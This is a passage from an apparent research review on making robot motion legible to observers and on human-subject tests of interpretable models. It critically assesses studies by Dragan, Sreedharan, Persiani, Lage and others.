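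Dragan later showed 16 people an example of HERB's predictable motion before asking which of the two paths they expected in a new scene. About 70%, or roughly 11 people, chose the predictable one. The thesis reports this as significantly better than chance, but 16 coin tosses give at least 11 heads about one time in ten. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that watching a robot teaches people what to expect from it, though it may well do so.

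### How much exaggeration is too much?

In a second study, Dragan and Srinivasa varied the size of the trust region. They made seven videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals. One showed the most predictable path, and the others showed the most legible paths for β = 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They recruited 320 people, who each watched one 28-second video and stopped it when they knew the goal. After removing incomplete answers and people who failed an attention check, they had 297 responses.

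This time the effect was larger, and β explained about 20% of the variation in scores. Every path with β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable path. The average score was highest at β = 40 and did not fall significantly at higher values, even at 320, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to fall when β was large enough.

The individual answers suggested that this was because most people at β = 320 either guessed almost at once or waited until the end, so the score contained little information about how the middle of the movement looked. The researchers therefore ran a follow-up in which 90 people watched the first half of a path, then named the goal and rated their confidence. Accuracy and confidence were both higher for the β = 40 path than for the predictable path or the β = 320 path. People who saw the β = 320 path were also much more inclined to believe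 that the dot was heading for neither goal.

(The article prints a p-value of 0.45 for the difference in confidence between 40 and 320. The test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.02, so this looks like another misprint.)

The original study gives strong evidence that some exaggeration helps. The evidence for an upper limit is a little weaker because it depends on a measure that the researchers introduced after their first one failed to show a decline. Still, people's belief that the robot was heading for "neither goal" is what we would expect if they had stopped reasoning as the observer model assumes.

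The best value of β, 40, applies only to this scene and cost function. A designer with a different robot would have to find β again, by testing values on people or by estimating how ambiguous the scene is.

### Explicability

In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) distinguish a third property, explicability. A plan is explicable if it is close to what an observer who knows the goal would expect. They use "predictable" more narrowly, for a plan whose remaining steps the observer can foresee. Suppose a robot can reach a door by going round either side of a table, and both routes are equally short. Either route is explicable, but an observer can't tell which one the robot will take until it sets off. If a robot made a strange opening move that left only one way to finish, its next steps would be predictable, but the plan as a whole would be inexplicable.

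In these terms, the score exp(−C) is closer to a measure of explicability than of predictability, because it depends on how well a path meets expectations, not on how many other paths meet them equally well.

*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) puts explicability, legibility and predictability into one observer model. Its main innovation is an extra hypothesis that the observer doesn't understand what the robot is doing, which gives every behaviour the same small probability, as if the robot moved at random. Explicability is the total probability of all the other hypotheses, and legibility is the probability of those that include the true goal. Predictability is the probability that the observer gives to the way the robot will actually finish.

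We can add this hypothesis to the two-cup example. Each cup gets a weight of exp(−d), where d is how much longer the path through the halfway point is than the direct path to that cup. Suppose "something else" always has a weight of 0.05. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities.

| Halfway point | Length of path to true goal | P(true goal), cups only | P(true goal), with "something else" | P("something else") |
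|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | 4.12 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| (1.5, 2) | 4.56 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| (3, 2) | 6.43 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| (10, 2) | 19.42 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A wider detour always looks better when the cups are the only possible goals, but once "something else" is added as a hypothesis, a moderate detour helps and a large one makes the goal less clear, even without a separate limit on C. Dragan's thesis describes the trust region as an approximation to this, since limiting the cost also limits how plausible "something else" can become. Both versions require choosing a number, since the table depends on the weight of 0.05 and the trust region depends on β.

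In the model of Sreedharan and colleagues, an inexplicable plan can't be legible, because the observer assigns most of the probability to "something else". They tested this with drawings of a robot in an office that might be fetching coffee or mail. The robot could not turn back, so once it had gone far enough to one side, it could no longer reach the mail. Under the older definition of legibility, that made coffee the obvious goal. But when the robot took a roundabout route of this kind, 27 of 30 people thought it was fetching neither, while 28 of 31 correctly chose coffee when it took a sensible route.

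The researchers had told participants that the robot might have other tasks, and added a plant and a rubbish bin to the drawings. This made "neither" an easy answer, and people who were sure there were only two possible goals might have answered differently. But both groups had the same instructions, so the contrast between the routes is convincing. Real rooms also contain many objects that could be a robot's goal.

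In another experiment, 22 people compared the same indirect route on two maps. They found it more surprising on the map that had more routes close to the expected one (8.2 against 7.6 out of 10). The difference is small, but exp(−C) would give the route the same score on both maps, because it doesn't account for the better routes available.

### Working and walking near a robot

For the thesis, 18 people filled tea orders with the robot HERB. HERB reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients, which is harder than watching a video. On the order where the cups stood close together, people identified the cup 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion, but there was no difference on an order where the cups were far apart.

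The time saved did not fully carry over to the task, which people finished only slightly sooner. The difference could have been due to chance, partly because some people looked back at the robot to check their guess. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion. They also tended to rate it as more predictable than the predictable motion, and some wrongly remembered the direct reach as starting towards the other cup. Dragan suggests that when a movement makes the goal easy to infer, people come to see it as the natural way to move. If so, asking people whether a motion matched their expectations may partly measure how useful they found it.

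These experiments all assume that the observer wants to know the robot's destination. Goyal and colleagues tested the assumption in a narrow hallway, where 45 people repeatedly walked past a robot coming the other way. One planner made the robot's destination legible, which gave people little new information because the robot could only be going to the far end. Other planners signalled which side the robot would pass on, and two of these also adapted to the side the person seemed to prefer.

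People rated the destination planner 4.6 on a nine-point scale of competence, a planner with no legibility term 5.1, and the two adaptive planners about 5.7. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, but both scored significantly lower than the adaptive planners. People also changed speed less abruptly when the robot signalled a side, even if it had picked that side at random and stuck to it.

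It is less certain that people could read the robot's intentions better. When asked whether they could quickly tell where it was going, they rated no planner significantly higher than any other. They also rated the planner that signalled a fixed side no better overall than the one with no legibility term. The adaptive planners may have seemed more competent mainly because they got out of people's way.

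### Readable behaviour from an unreadable planner

The legibility score rates the robot's path, not how the robot chose it, so raising the score doesn't make the robot's software any easier to understand. The same movement would get the same score whether it came from an optimiser with a few lines of mathematics, a neural network trained with a legibility term or a recording of a human arm. Someone who watches a legible reach can tell which cup the robot is reaching for, but not why it is reaching for that cup or what it would do if a child's hand got in the way.

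Dragan shows that a designer can also use the same formulas to deceive the observer, by making the planner maximise the probability the observer assigns to a goal that the robot doesn't have. With two possible goals, this is the same as minimising legibility. For example, a robot reaching for one of two cups moves towards the wrong cup and turns to its actual goal at the end. Until it turns, an observer can't distinguish this motion from a legible reach for the wrong cup.

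People can also read intentions into motion that was not meant to convey any. In the tea experiment, HERB sometimes used a standard planner that builds its path partly from random samples and does not model the observer. One participant thought the robot was "playing on purpose", and another said it had tricked them. A couple of people rated this planner the most intelligent of the three.

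## Do legibility penalties carry over to learned policies?

Dragan and Srinivasa's planner adjusts a whole path at once, using a known function to score each path it considers. Many robots and software agents instead follow a learned policy, a rule produced by training that picks an action for each situation. Researchers have made learned policies more legible by changing how the agent chooses each action and by changing the data it learns from.

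### Adjusting the value of each action

Persiani and Hellström change the choice of action. Their agents use Q-learning, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, based on the reward that is likely to follow. Normally the agent takes the action with the highest value. Suppose it has several trained policies, one for each thing it might be trying to do, and is currently following the policy π_R. Persiani and Hellström leave the training untouched and adjust the values afterwards:

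Q_leg(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · log P(π_R | s, a)

P(π_R | s, a) is the probability an observer would assign to the correct policy, π_R, after seeing action a in state s. If the observer initially considers every policy equally likely, this is the probability of the action under π_R divided by the sum of its probabilities under all the policies. The logarithm is zero when the observer would be certain of π_R and negative otherwise, so α sets the strength of the penalty.

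For example, suppose moving up has a value of 1.0 and moving right has a value of 0.9. Another policy is just as likely to move up, so the observer gives the correct policy a probability of 0.5 after that move, compared with 0.9 after a move to the right. The adjusted values are 1.0 − 0.69α for moving up and 0.9 − 0.11α for moving right, so the agent moves right once α exceeds about 0.17.

The main test used a simulated tunnel containing coloured patches and obstacles. The agent earned one point for each cell of its own colour and lost ten points for hitting an obstacle, which also ended the run. Other colours earned nothing, so an ordinary agent wandered across them and looked as if it might be collecting them. Persiani and Hellström ran 200 tunnels with four colours at each penalty strength.

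| α | Modelled legibility | Share of possible reward, own colour | Share of possible reward, other colours | Tunnels completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 87% |

Modelled legibility is the average probability that the observer model gives to the right policy. With four colours, guessing would give 0.25, so the ordinary agent was barely legible. Most of the improvement came by α = 1. Raising α to 5 added only 0.03, while the share of runs that ended in a collision rose from 5% to 13%. At α = 5, an action that leaves the right policy with a probability of 0.1 loses 11.5 points, more than the ten points lost for a collision. This may explain some of the collisions.

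Persiani and Hellström report noticeable losses only at high penalty strengths. This is true of the reward, but even α = 0.1 raised collisions from about 2 to about 10 in 200 runs. A designer would want to rule out dangerous actions before applying the penalty.

The experiment used a modelled observer instead of people. This observer used the agent's own action values, knew all four candidate policies and judged each action separately. A person could combine evidence from many steps and so might do better than 0.51, but might also expect a colour-seeking agent to behave differently. The method allows the observer to have its own action values, but someone would first have to find out what people expect.

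Its main advantage over path-based legibility is that it doesn't need a destination. A designer can apply it to an agent that collects things or patrols indefinitely, as long as they can train a policy for each alternative the observer might consider.

### How a diffusion model produces motion

Many robots learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, often with a diffusion model. During training, the software adds random noise to a demonstrated motion, and a network learns to estimate that noise. To produce a new motion, the robot starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time:

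X_{k−1} = c · (X_k − γ · ε(O, X_k, k) + z)

X_k is the motion with k steps of noise removal left. The network's estimate of the noise, ε, depends on the situation O, which includes the goal and the robot's current position. The numbers c and γ control the size of each step, and z is a little fresh noise that lets the robot produce different motions in the same situation. The final motion, X_0, is similar to the demonstrations.

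The training loss measures only how well the network estimates noise, so if the demonstrations include both direct and curved motions, the model learns to produce both. Legibility Diffuser (2024) pushes the motion away from the wrong goal during noise removal. Two newer methods control legibility mainly through the training data, using a formula to label or select demonstrations, and neither adds a legibility penalty to the loss.

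### Asking for a degree of legibility

Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, trained a model that takes the desired legibility as an input. They generated a varied set of curved paths to each goal and scored every point x on a path by how strongly its position suggests the true goal g*:

φ(x) = −log P(g* | x), where P(g | x) ∝ exp(−‖x − g‖² / 2σ²)

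A low φ means the position makes the goal clear. Suppose the robot is reaching for a cup at (1, 4), with another cup at (−1, 4), and σ is 1. With the hand at (0.5, 2), the target cup has a probability of 0.73. If the hand swings out to (1.5, 2), this rises to 0.95.

To score a path, Shi and colleagues add up φ over its points, giving early points more weight. They then rank the N paths to the same goal from least to most legible and convert each rank to a label:

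ℓ = 2 · rank / N − 1

The 750th of 1,000 paths gets a label of 0.5. One diffusion model learns to generate a path with a requested label, and a second turns the path into robot actions.

The formula for φ ignores the length of the route, so wider swings keep improving the score, as they did in Dragan and Srinivasa's formula. Here the training paths act somewhat like a trust region, because the model is unlikely to produce a swing much wider than any in those paths, but they don't guarantee a maximum cost.

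The ranking gives a label of 0 to the path in the middle of the legibility order. Shi and colleagues describe this label as the most predictable motion, but the middle path is the straight one only if about as many training paths are less legible than the straight path as are more legible.

They tested the model on simulated reaching tasks with two blocks. At the highest legibility label in the 3D task, it scored 3.88 for one block and 3.95 for the other on a measure of distance from the wrong block, compared with 3.85 and 3.95 for Legibility Diffuser and 3.05 and 3.24 for an ordinary diffusion model. All three methods always reached the right block. The new model therefore matched Legibility Diffuser at full legibility, and it could also produce intermediate or deliberately ambiguous motions. However, they evaluated the results only with formulas, and a detour that pointed at neither block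 would also raise the distance score.

### Being legible only when necessary

Exaggerated motion wastes time when the goal is already obvious. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) therefore built a system that can switch between legible and efficient motion. They trained a diffusion model with about 70 million weights on 200 demonstrations and froze it. They then trained two add-on modules of about a million weights each, one on the most legible 20% of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient 20%. Each module scales and shifts the activations h in the middle of the frozen network, from h to γh + β, where γ and β depend on the layout of the goals.

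The system uses a geometric test to choose between modules. It draws an ellipse that starts near the robot and extends around the target. If another possible goal falls inside the ellipse, the system uses the legible module, and otherwise it uses the efficient one.

The table gives the results for a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks. Detachment measures distance from the wrong block, and efficiency is higher for shorter paths. Both are scaled so that the training demonstrations range from 0 to 1.

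| Method | Detachment, ambiguous scenes | Efficiency, ambiguous scenes | Detachment, clear scenes | Efficiency, clear scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Style switching | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Switching made paths moderately more legible where that was needed and kept them short elsewhere. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also combined the two scores into one that gives legibility more weight when the goals are close together. On this combined score, Legibility Diffuser did slightly better in ambiguous scenes (0.61 against 0.58), and switching did much better in clear ones (0.74 against 0.43). Switching's lead in clear scenes is unsurprising, because the combined score gives legibility less weight there, as the switch does. The team wrote its own version of Legibility Diffuser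 because the original code was unavailable, so the method's low efficiency may partly reflect the team's settings.

The system also worked on a real robot arm, but legibility was again measured only with formulas. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

### Do the formulas agree with people?

Wallkotter and colleagues tested earlier legibility formulas by comparing their scores with people's guesses. They designed eight motions by hand, so that no formula would be judged only on motions it had produced. Each of the 640 participants watched one motion of a robot arm, stopped at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the path, and guessed which of three objects the arm was reaching for.

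For most of the ten formulas, the correlation with people's accuracy had a magnitude of around 0.5, and for some it was negative. The formulas from reinforcement learning did badly because they subtract points for longer paths. A clip that shows more of the motion has a longer path, but it also makes the goal easier to guess. If a legibility score includes a penalty for inefficiency, the total may therefore no longer measure legibility.

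In a second test, 102 people saw two simulated motions from three angles. Their accuracy depended on the angle, but eight of the ten formulas gave a motion the same score from every angle. The scores from Dragan and Srinivasa's formula correlated negatively with people's guesses because it rated the straighter path as more legible. With only two motions, one wrong ranking can reverse the correlation, so this result is weak evidence about the formula in general.

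The formula that agreed best with people in the first test includes human guesses in its calculation, so using it takes as much effort as asking people directly. Wallkotter and colleagues used the settings from the original papers and suggest that tuning might improve the other formulas. Their study predates both newer diffusion methods, so we don't know how well the scores used with those methods would agree with people.

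### Where people do benefit

The clearest benefits come from scenes with two possible goals. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that helps a person steer towards an object. The robot infers which object the person wants and chooses its action using a progress score plus λ times a legibility score. This resembles Persiani and Hellström's method, but the progress score comes from a distance formula instead of training. The legibility score is the log-probability of the action if a person wanted the inferred object, minus its log-probability if they wanted the most confusable alternative.

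In a simulation, 20 people steered towards one of two nearby objects and, when the software paused halfway, guessed which object the robot had inferred. They were right 54% of the time at λ = 0, 96% at λ = 5 and 99% at λ = 10. The average rating for collaboration rose from 4.25 out of 10 to about 7 at both higher values of λ, but some people found the robot too assertive at λ = 10.

In a test with a real robot arm and 15 people, legible motion reduced steering effort by 27%, but the task took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). The reduced effort could be worth the extra time for the intended users, people with motor impairments.

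Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (2024), in *Legibot*, tested a planner for a restaurant robot. Its cost function is

C = C_task + λ_sim · C_sim + λ_fov · C_fov

C_sim is high when the robot's movement resembles the path an observer would expect it to take to another customer, and low when it resembles the expected path to the right one. C_fov encourages the robot to stay where the customer can see it. The designer sets the weights of both terms by hand.

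In an online study, 132 people watched videos from a customer's viewpoint and guessed which of two customers the robot was approaching. The legible planner improved their guesses in the first two quarters of the journey but not in the third, probably because the destination was fairly obvious by then. Guesses were scored from 0 to 1, with early guesses given more weight, and the confidence interval was 0.75 to 0.85 for the legible planner and 0.5 to 0.6 for the ordinary one. Amirian and colleagues had hoped for 0.8 to 1. They warn that the similarity term can make the robot zigzag, and they leave open how to choose the weights.

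### When the observer model is wrong

All of these methods depend on assumptions about the person watching. Persiani and Hellström assume that the observer shares the agent's values, Shi and colleagues assume that the observer judges by distance, and Jacquet Crétides and colleagues replace the observer with an ellipse. None of them fitted their model to people's guesses. If a model is wrong, increasing the penalty makes the motion clearer to the modelled observer but may not help a real one.

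The number and arrangement of objects can affect how well a method works. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch real robots reach for objects on two tables, one with five objects in a row and the other with 20 crowded together. They compared a new planner, which steers the arm away from other objects, with an older planner that Wallkotter and colleagues had recommended as the best overall. The planners performed about equally well on the tidy table, but on the cluttered one people's guesses were closer to the right object with the new planner.

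Both planners did worse in clutter. Part of the drop may be due to having 20 objects to choose from instead of five, so the study can't isolate the effect of crowding. It still shows that a test on a tidy table can miss a difference that matters elsewhere. Many participants asked for smoother motion, and many recommended straight lines, the opposite of what legibility formulas usually produce.

A planner may also communicate something that people don't need to know, such as the robot's destination in the hallway study by Goyal and colleagues. Besides collecting ratings, they measured how long before their closest approach the robot and the person were on course to pass comfortably. The lead time was 1.2 to 1.6 seconds for robots that signalled a passing side, 0.3 seconds with no signal and 0.1 seconds for a robot that signalled its destination. A robot that moved aside early would do better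 on this measure even if nobody understood its signal, so the measure is better evidence of smooth passing than of legibility.

Goyal and colleagues then tested 45 more people who were listening to a recording and answering questions on a phone as they walked. They rated the legible and ordinary planners about equally, but still got onto a comfortable course earlier with the legible ones (1.8 and 2.4 seconds, against 0.8 with the ordinary ones). So distraction did not remove the practical benefit, though people no longer seemed to notice it.

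Making the goal clear early helps only if people use the information. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could take hold of the arm whenever they thought it was about to make a mistake. Legible motion had no significant effect on how often they missed a necessary correction or made an unnecessary one, although the researchers had expected it to help people recognise mistakes.

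The robot's accuracy mattered more. People failed to correct 11% of the mistakes made by a robot that was usually wrong, compared with 3% for one that was usually right. They also made unnecessary corrections more often with the better robot (10% against 2%), perhaps because they held it to a higher standard.

The study may have found no benefit from legibility for several reasons. With only ten people in each group, it could have missed a moderate benefit. People also tended to intervene late. With legible motion, an average of 4% of the path remained when they corrected the worse robot, and 16% when they corrected the better one. By then the goal was probably clear however the arm had moved. Half of the planned mistakes were also near misses, where the robot would put the shape on the table close to the right hole. Exaggerating the motion to distinguish one hole from another would do little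 to reveal such a mistake.

Motion is sometimes the wrong way to communicate. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. Participants were right about 14% of the time with no signal, 44% when the robot leaned or gestured, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text. The gestures were not optimised for legibility, so better ones might narrow the gap. But the text stated the robot's next action directly, so it depended much less on a model of how people interpret movement.

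Legible motion could make some mistakes worse. In the shared-control system, the person's share of control falls from 60% to as little as 20% as the robot becomes more confident and nears its inferred goal. If the robot confidently infers the wrong object, legible motion should make the mistake easier to notice, but the person will have less power to correct it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test it.

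## Do people understand the penalised models better?

Researchers who penalise networks for being complex rarely test whether people understand the networks better. For tree regularisation, the evidence from people consists of a few clinicians' comments. There are better experiments on the properties these penalties reward, such as few inputs, few rules and short paths. Most of these experiments use small models that researchers wrote by hand or trained in the ordinary way, so they show what a successful penalty could do for people, but not whether a penalised network is easier to understand.

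A person who understands a model might be able to predict its output, notice when it is wrong, or make better decisions with its help. In experiments, being able to predict a model's output often doesn't help people do the other two.

### Two inputs or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested all three abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model.

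The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who all saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as its size and its distance from the subway. Some had a model that used only two of these facts, and others had a model that used all eight. Within each group, about half saw the model's formula and the rest saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. The two-input formula was simple enough for mental arithmetic:

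price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A 925-square-foot flat with one bathroom comes to $1,015,000. The researchers chose typical flats for which both models predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000, so the groups differed only in how the model was presented. People practised on ten flats, then worked through twelve new ones. For each new flat, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

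People who saw the two-input formula predicted the model best. Judging from the published test statistics, their errors were about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than the average of the other three groups, a large effect. People who saw the eight-input formula did worst, slightly worse even than people who saw no formula. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave the same pattern. This is good evidence that sparsity helps people simulate a model, at least when they can see the formula.

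### Trust and mistakes

People who could better predict the model's estimates did not follow them more closely. On typical flats, the estimates of people who saw the two-input model and its formula were no closer to their model's than those of people who had the eight-input model without its formula. People with the two-input formula reported slightly more confidence in the model in the first experiment (0.25 points on a five-point scale), but not significantly more in the second.

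The third experiment asked 999 people for an estimate before and after they saw the model's prediction, and measured how far they moved towards it:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The same two groups again did not differ significantly.

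Simpler models did little to improve people's decisions either. People given any of the models priced typical flats more accurately than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions. The two-input formula gave no clear advantage, and people with the eight-input formula made the largest errors.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. Its formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so the researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who didn't, even though seeing it should make the mistake easier to spot. The table gives this difference in standard deviations, calculated from the test statistics.

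| Experiment | People compared | Set-up | Shortfall in correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 598 | Prices a tenth as high | 0.34 |
| 3 | 802 | People priced every flat before seeing the model | 0.01 |
| 4 | 397 | Two-input model, no warning | 0.37 |
| 4 | 403 | Two-input model, with a warning that the flat was unusual | 0.00 |

The researchers suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the flat. This would explain why the shortfall vanished when people had already studied the flat or been warned about it. The warning may not remove the shortfall entirely. A shortfall of 0.16 remained for an even stranger flat, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, but this may be due to chance.

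The harm came from displaying the formula, and the number of inputs had no strong effect on whether people corrected the mistake. So a sparser model was easier to predict, but its errors were not clearly easier to catch. (Similarly, legible motion helped people guess a robot's goal but did not measurably help supervisors correct its mistakes.)

Reading the formula did help the researchers work out which flats the model would misprice. Wong and colleagues also found a reversed bias by studying a sparse last layer. A readable model may therefore help an auditor who has time to look for weaknesses, even if it doesn't help someone handling one case after another. The experiments tested laypeople on a single kind of model. The two-input model may have looked crude to people who could see six facts it ignored.

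### Which kinds of complexity slow people down?

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied decision sets, which are lists of independent if-then rules. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants had to choose a recommendation that followed from the rules, check a given recommendation, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

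The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take too long over any one question. The results therefore describe people who are fairly comfortable with logical rules. The table shows how many more seconds a correct answer took for each addition.

| Addition to the rules | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
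| One more term in each rule's output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more appearance of the relevant facts | 1.9 | 0.9 |

An intermediate concept is a combination of facts that other rules use, such as "cough or sore throat". Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, whereas going from two rules to ten added only eight or nine. The effect of repeating facts was not statistically significant. (The paper describes the effects of rules and terms as significant only for food, but its own table of p-values points to medicine.)

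The comparison between concepts and rules is slightly uneven. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the longer technical report, explains that people had to work through every concept to reach the answer but could skim past rules that didn't apply. The extra time spent on concepts may therefore reflect the number of necessary steps more than any special difficulty with concepts.

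The researchers expected people to be faster when the rules defined a name for a concept, as in "cold symptoms means cough or sore throat", and then used only the name. Instead, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled the concept out each time. Naming a concept can shorten the rules that use it, so a penalty on rule length could favour the version that takes people longer. However, the names were new to the participants, and a doctor might read a familiar medical term faster than its definition.

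Some methods for learning decision sets penalise overlap between rules. Lage and colleagues suggest that designers should worry less about such repetition and more about rule length and how the rules introduce concepts.

None of these kinds of complexity significantly reduced accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, so people probably coped with harder rules by taking longer, which a busy doctor may be unable to do. The type of question affected accuracy more. In the experiment on the number and length of rules, the odds of correctly saying whether a change would alter the answer were a quarter or less of the odds of correctly choosing a recommendation. Someone checking for discrimination needs to answer this harder kind of question, such as whether the model would have treated an applicant differently if she were a man.

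### Trees, tables and rules

Wu and colleagues penalised path length instead of the number of nodes because a reader follows only one path through a tree. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016) directly supports this choice. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues asked 69 computing students, data-mining experts and other specialists about small trees that sorted animals into classes such as birds and fish.

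The strongest influence was how deep into the tree people had to go to find the answer. When people classified an animal, greater depth significantly increased their response time in 13 of 18 comparisons and their reported difficulty in 16. The total number of leaves also mattered, but only when the question was not trivial. The measures Piltaver and colleagues recommend include a weighted sum of the depths of the leaves, which has the same form as average path length. Their trees had at most 11 leaves, so the study can't show whether a path length of 25 is manageable.

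People classified animals correctly 97.6% of the time, but got only 72.8% of answers right when they had to discover something from the tree, such as an unusual property of some birds in the data. Experts got 89% of these questions right and students 64%. Even with a very small tree, people who could follow the tests did not always see what the tree showed about the data.

The way a model is written down also affects how well people understand it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with trees and two kinds of rules. A decision table lists combinations of conditions in a grid, with a prediction for each. Business students with no experience of any of the formats classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly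 more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and also voted them the easiest to use. A tree can be rewritten as a table without changing any prediction, so a penalty on path length may leave out a large part of what makes a model readable. But people who use trees every day might do better with trees.

*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) comes closer to testing a penalty itself. Its method for learning rules builds in a preference for small models, which has the same effect as penalising size. In a test with 66 students, people took less than half as long to understand and apply the method's rules as they did with rules from two older methods, and their accuracy was among the highest. The method also makes rules more concise by letting one condition cover several values, so the improvement can't be attributed to the preference for small models alone.

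### Putting people in the training loop

A designer who doubts that path length or sparsity captures what people find easy can measure people directly. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, start from a standard statistical objective:

maximise over M: p(X | M) · p(M)

Here M is a model, X is the data, and p(X | M) is high when the model fits the data well. The second factor, p(M), is a prior that favours some models over others. Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives the usual sum of a loss and a penalty, with −log p(M) as the penalty. An L1 penalty corresponds to a prior that favours small weights. The new method bases the prior on how quickly people can work out a model's predictions.

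Testing a model on people is expensive, so the method first did as much as possible by computer. For each of two datasets, one on poisonous mushrooms and one on incomes, it trained 500 decision trees with randomly chosen settings, such as maximum depth. It kept only those that passed an accuracy threshold (95% for mushrooms and 80% for incomes) and treated them as about equally good. This relies on the Rashomon effect, as other interpretability penalties do.

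People then see a tree and the facts of a case, and say what the tree predicts. The score for model M on case x is

score(x, M) = max(T_max − T(x, M), 0)

where T(x, M) is people's average response time and T_max is a cap. With a cap of 60 seconds, a tree that takes 20 seconds scores 40. The prior is proportional to the average score over a sample of cases.

To choose the next tree, the method estimates how long each untested tree would take people, based on similar trees they have already tried. It also calculates how uncertain each estimate is. It then subtracts the uncertainty from the estimate and picks the tree with the lowest result. For example, if tree A has an estimate of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and tree B has an estimate of 23 seconds with an uncertainty of 8, the results are 18 for A and 15 for B. People try B next because it might be much faster.

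Lage and colleagues ran ten rounds on each dataset, with nine machine-learning researchers for the mushroom dataset and seven for the income dataset. Response times fell over the rounds by much more than the roughly two seconds one person gained by taking the same quiz ten times. The search arrived at a tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths for the mushroom dataset, and at the tree with the fewest inputs for the income dataset.

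If this difference is real, no single formula for Ω suits every task. But it could be due to chance, because the differences in response time were not statistically significant and there was only one run per dataset. The computer simulations, which treated one measure as the truth and optimised another, give stronger evidence against relying on one formula. The best tree by one measure could rank far down by another, and computing the right measure on a few cases often worked better than computing the wrong one on many.

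The method is hard to scale up. In a pilot with online workers, people averaged 31.6 seconds on a tree with medium paths and 30.9 on a tree with long ones, with an uncertainty of two or three seconds in each average. A full run with that many workers would have cost about $1,000 and might still have been too noisy to guide the search. Using the same few people throughout reduced the noise but also fitted the model to those people. The method can also handle neural networks by fitting a small tree around each case, but the researchers tested this only with computed measures in place of people.

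Response time is a proxy for understanding. The accuracy threshold keeps an uninformative one-test tree from being chosen just because it is quick to read. But the apartment experiments suggest that the tree people can simulate fastest may not be the one whose mistakes they notice. The researchers allow for other scores, including how well people detect errors, but did not test them.

### Judging whether a prediction is right

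A common argument for simpler models is still that sparsity helps people simulate them. *Literati* (2026), which introduces a way to train compact trees, describes sparsity as the property that most directly helps people reproduce a prediction. The human studies broadly support this, but they give much less reason to expect that people will detect errors or make decisions better.

In *Clarity* (2026), participants judged whether a model was correct, a task closer to error detection. The models first score concepts that people can name, such as a pattern of feathers, and then combine a limited number of them into a prediction. Participants saw up to 70 of a model's most active concepts, coloured green if they supported the prediction and red if they opposed it. In the models that scored well on the paper's own measure of clarity, a few relevant concepts dominated.

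This task is more demanding than working through a tree, because people must judge whether the evidence makes sense. But the people doing it saw only the concepts. The participants who overlooked the three bathrooms could see the facts about the flat, and the formula seems to have distracted them. A study that shows people only the explanation can't detect that problem.

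## Does training on a measure of interpretability spoil the measure?

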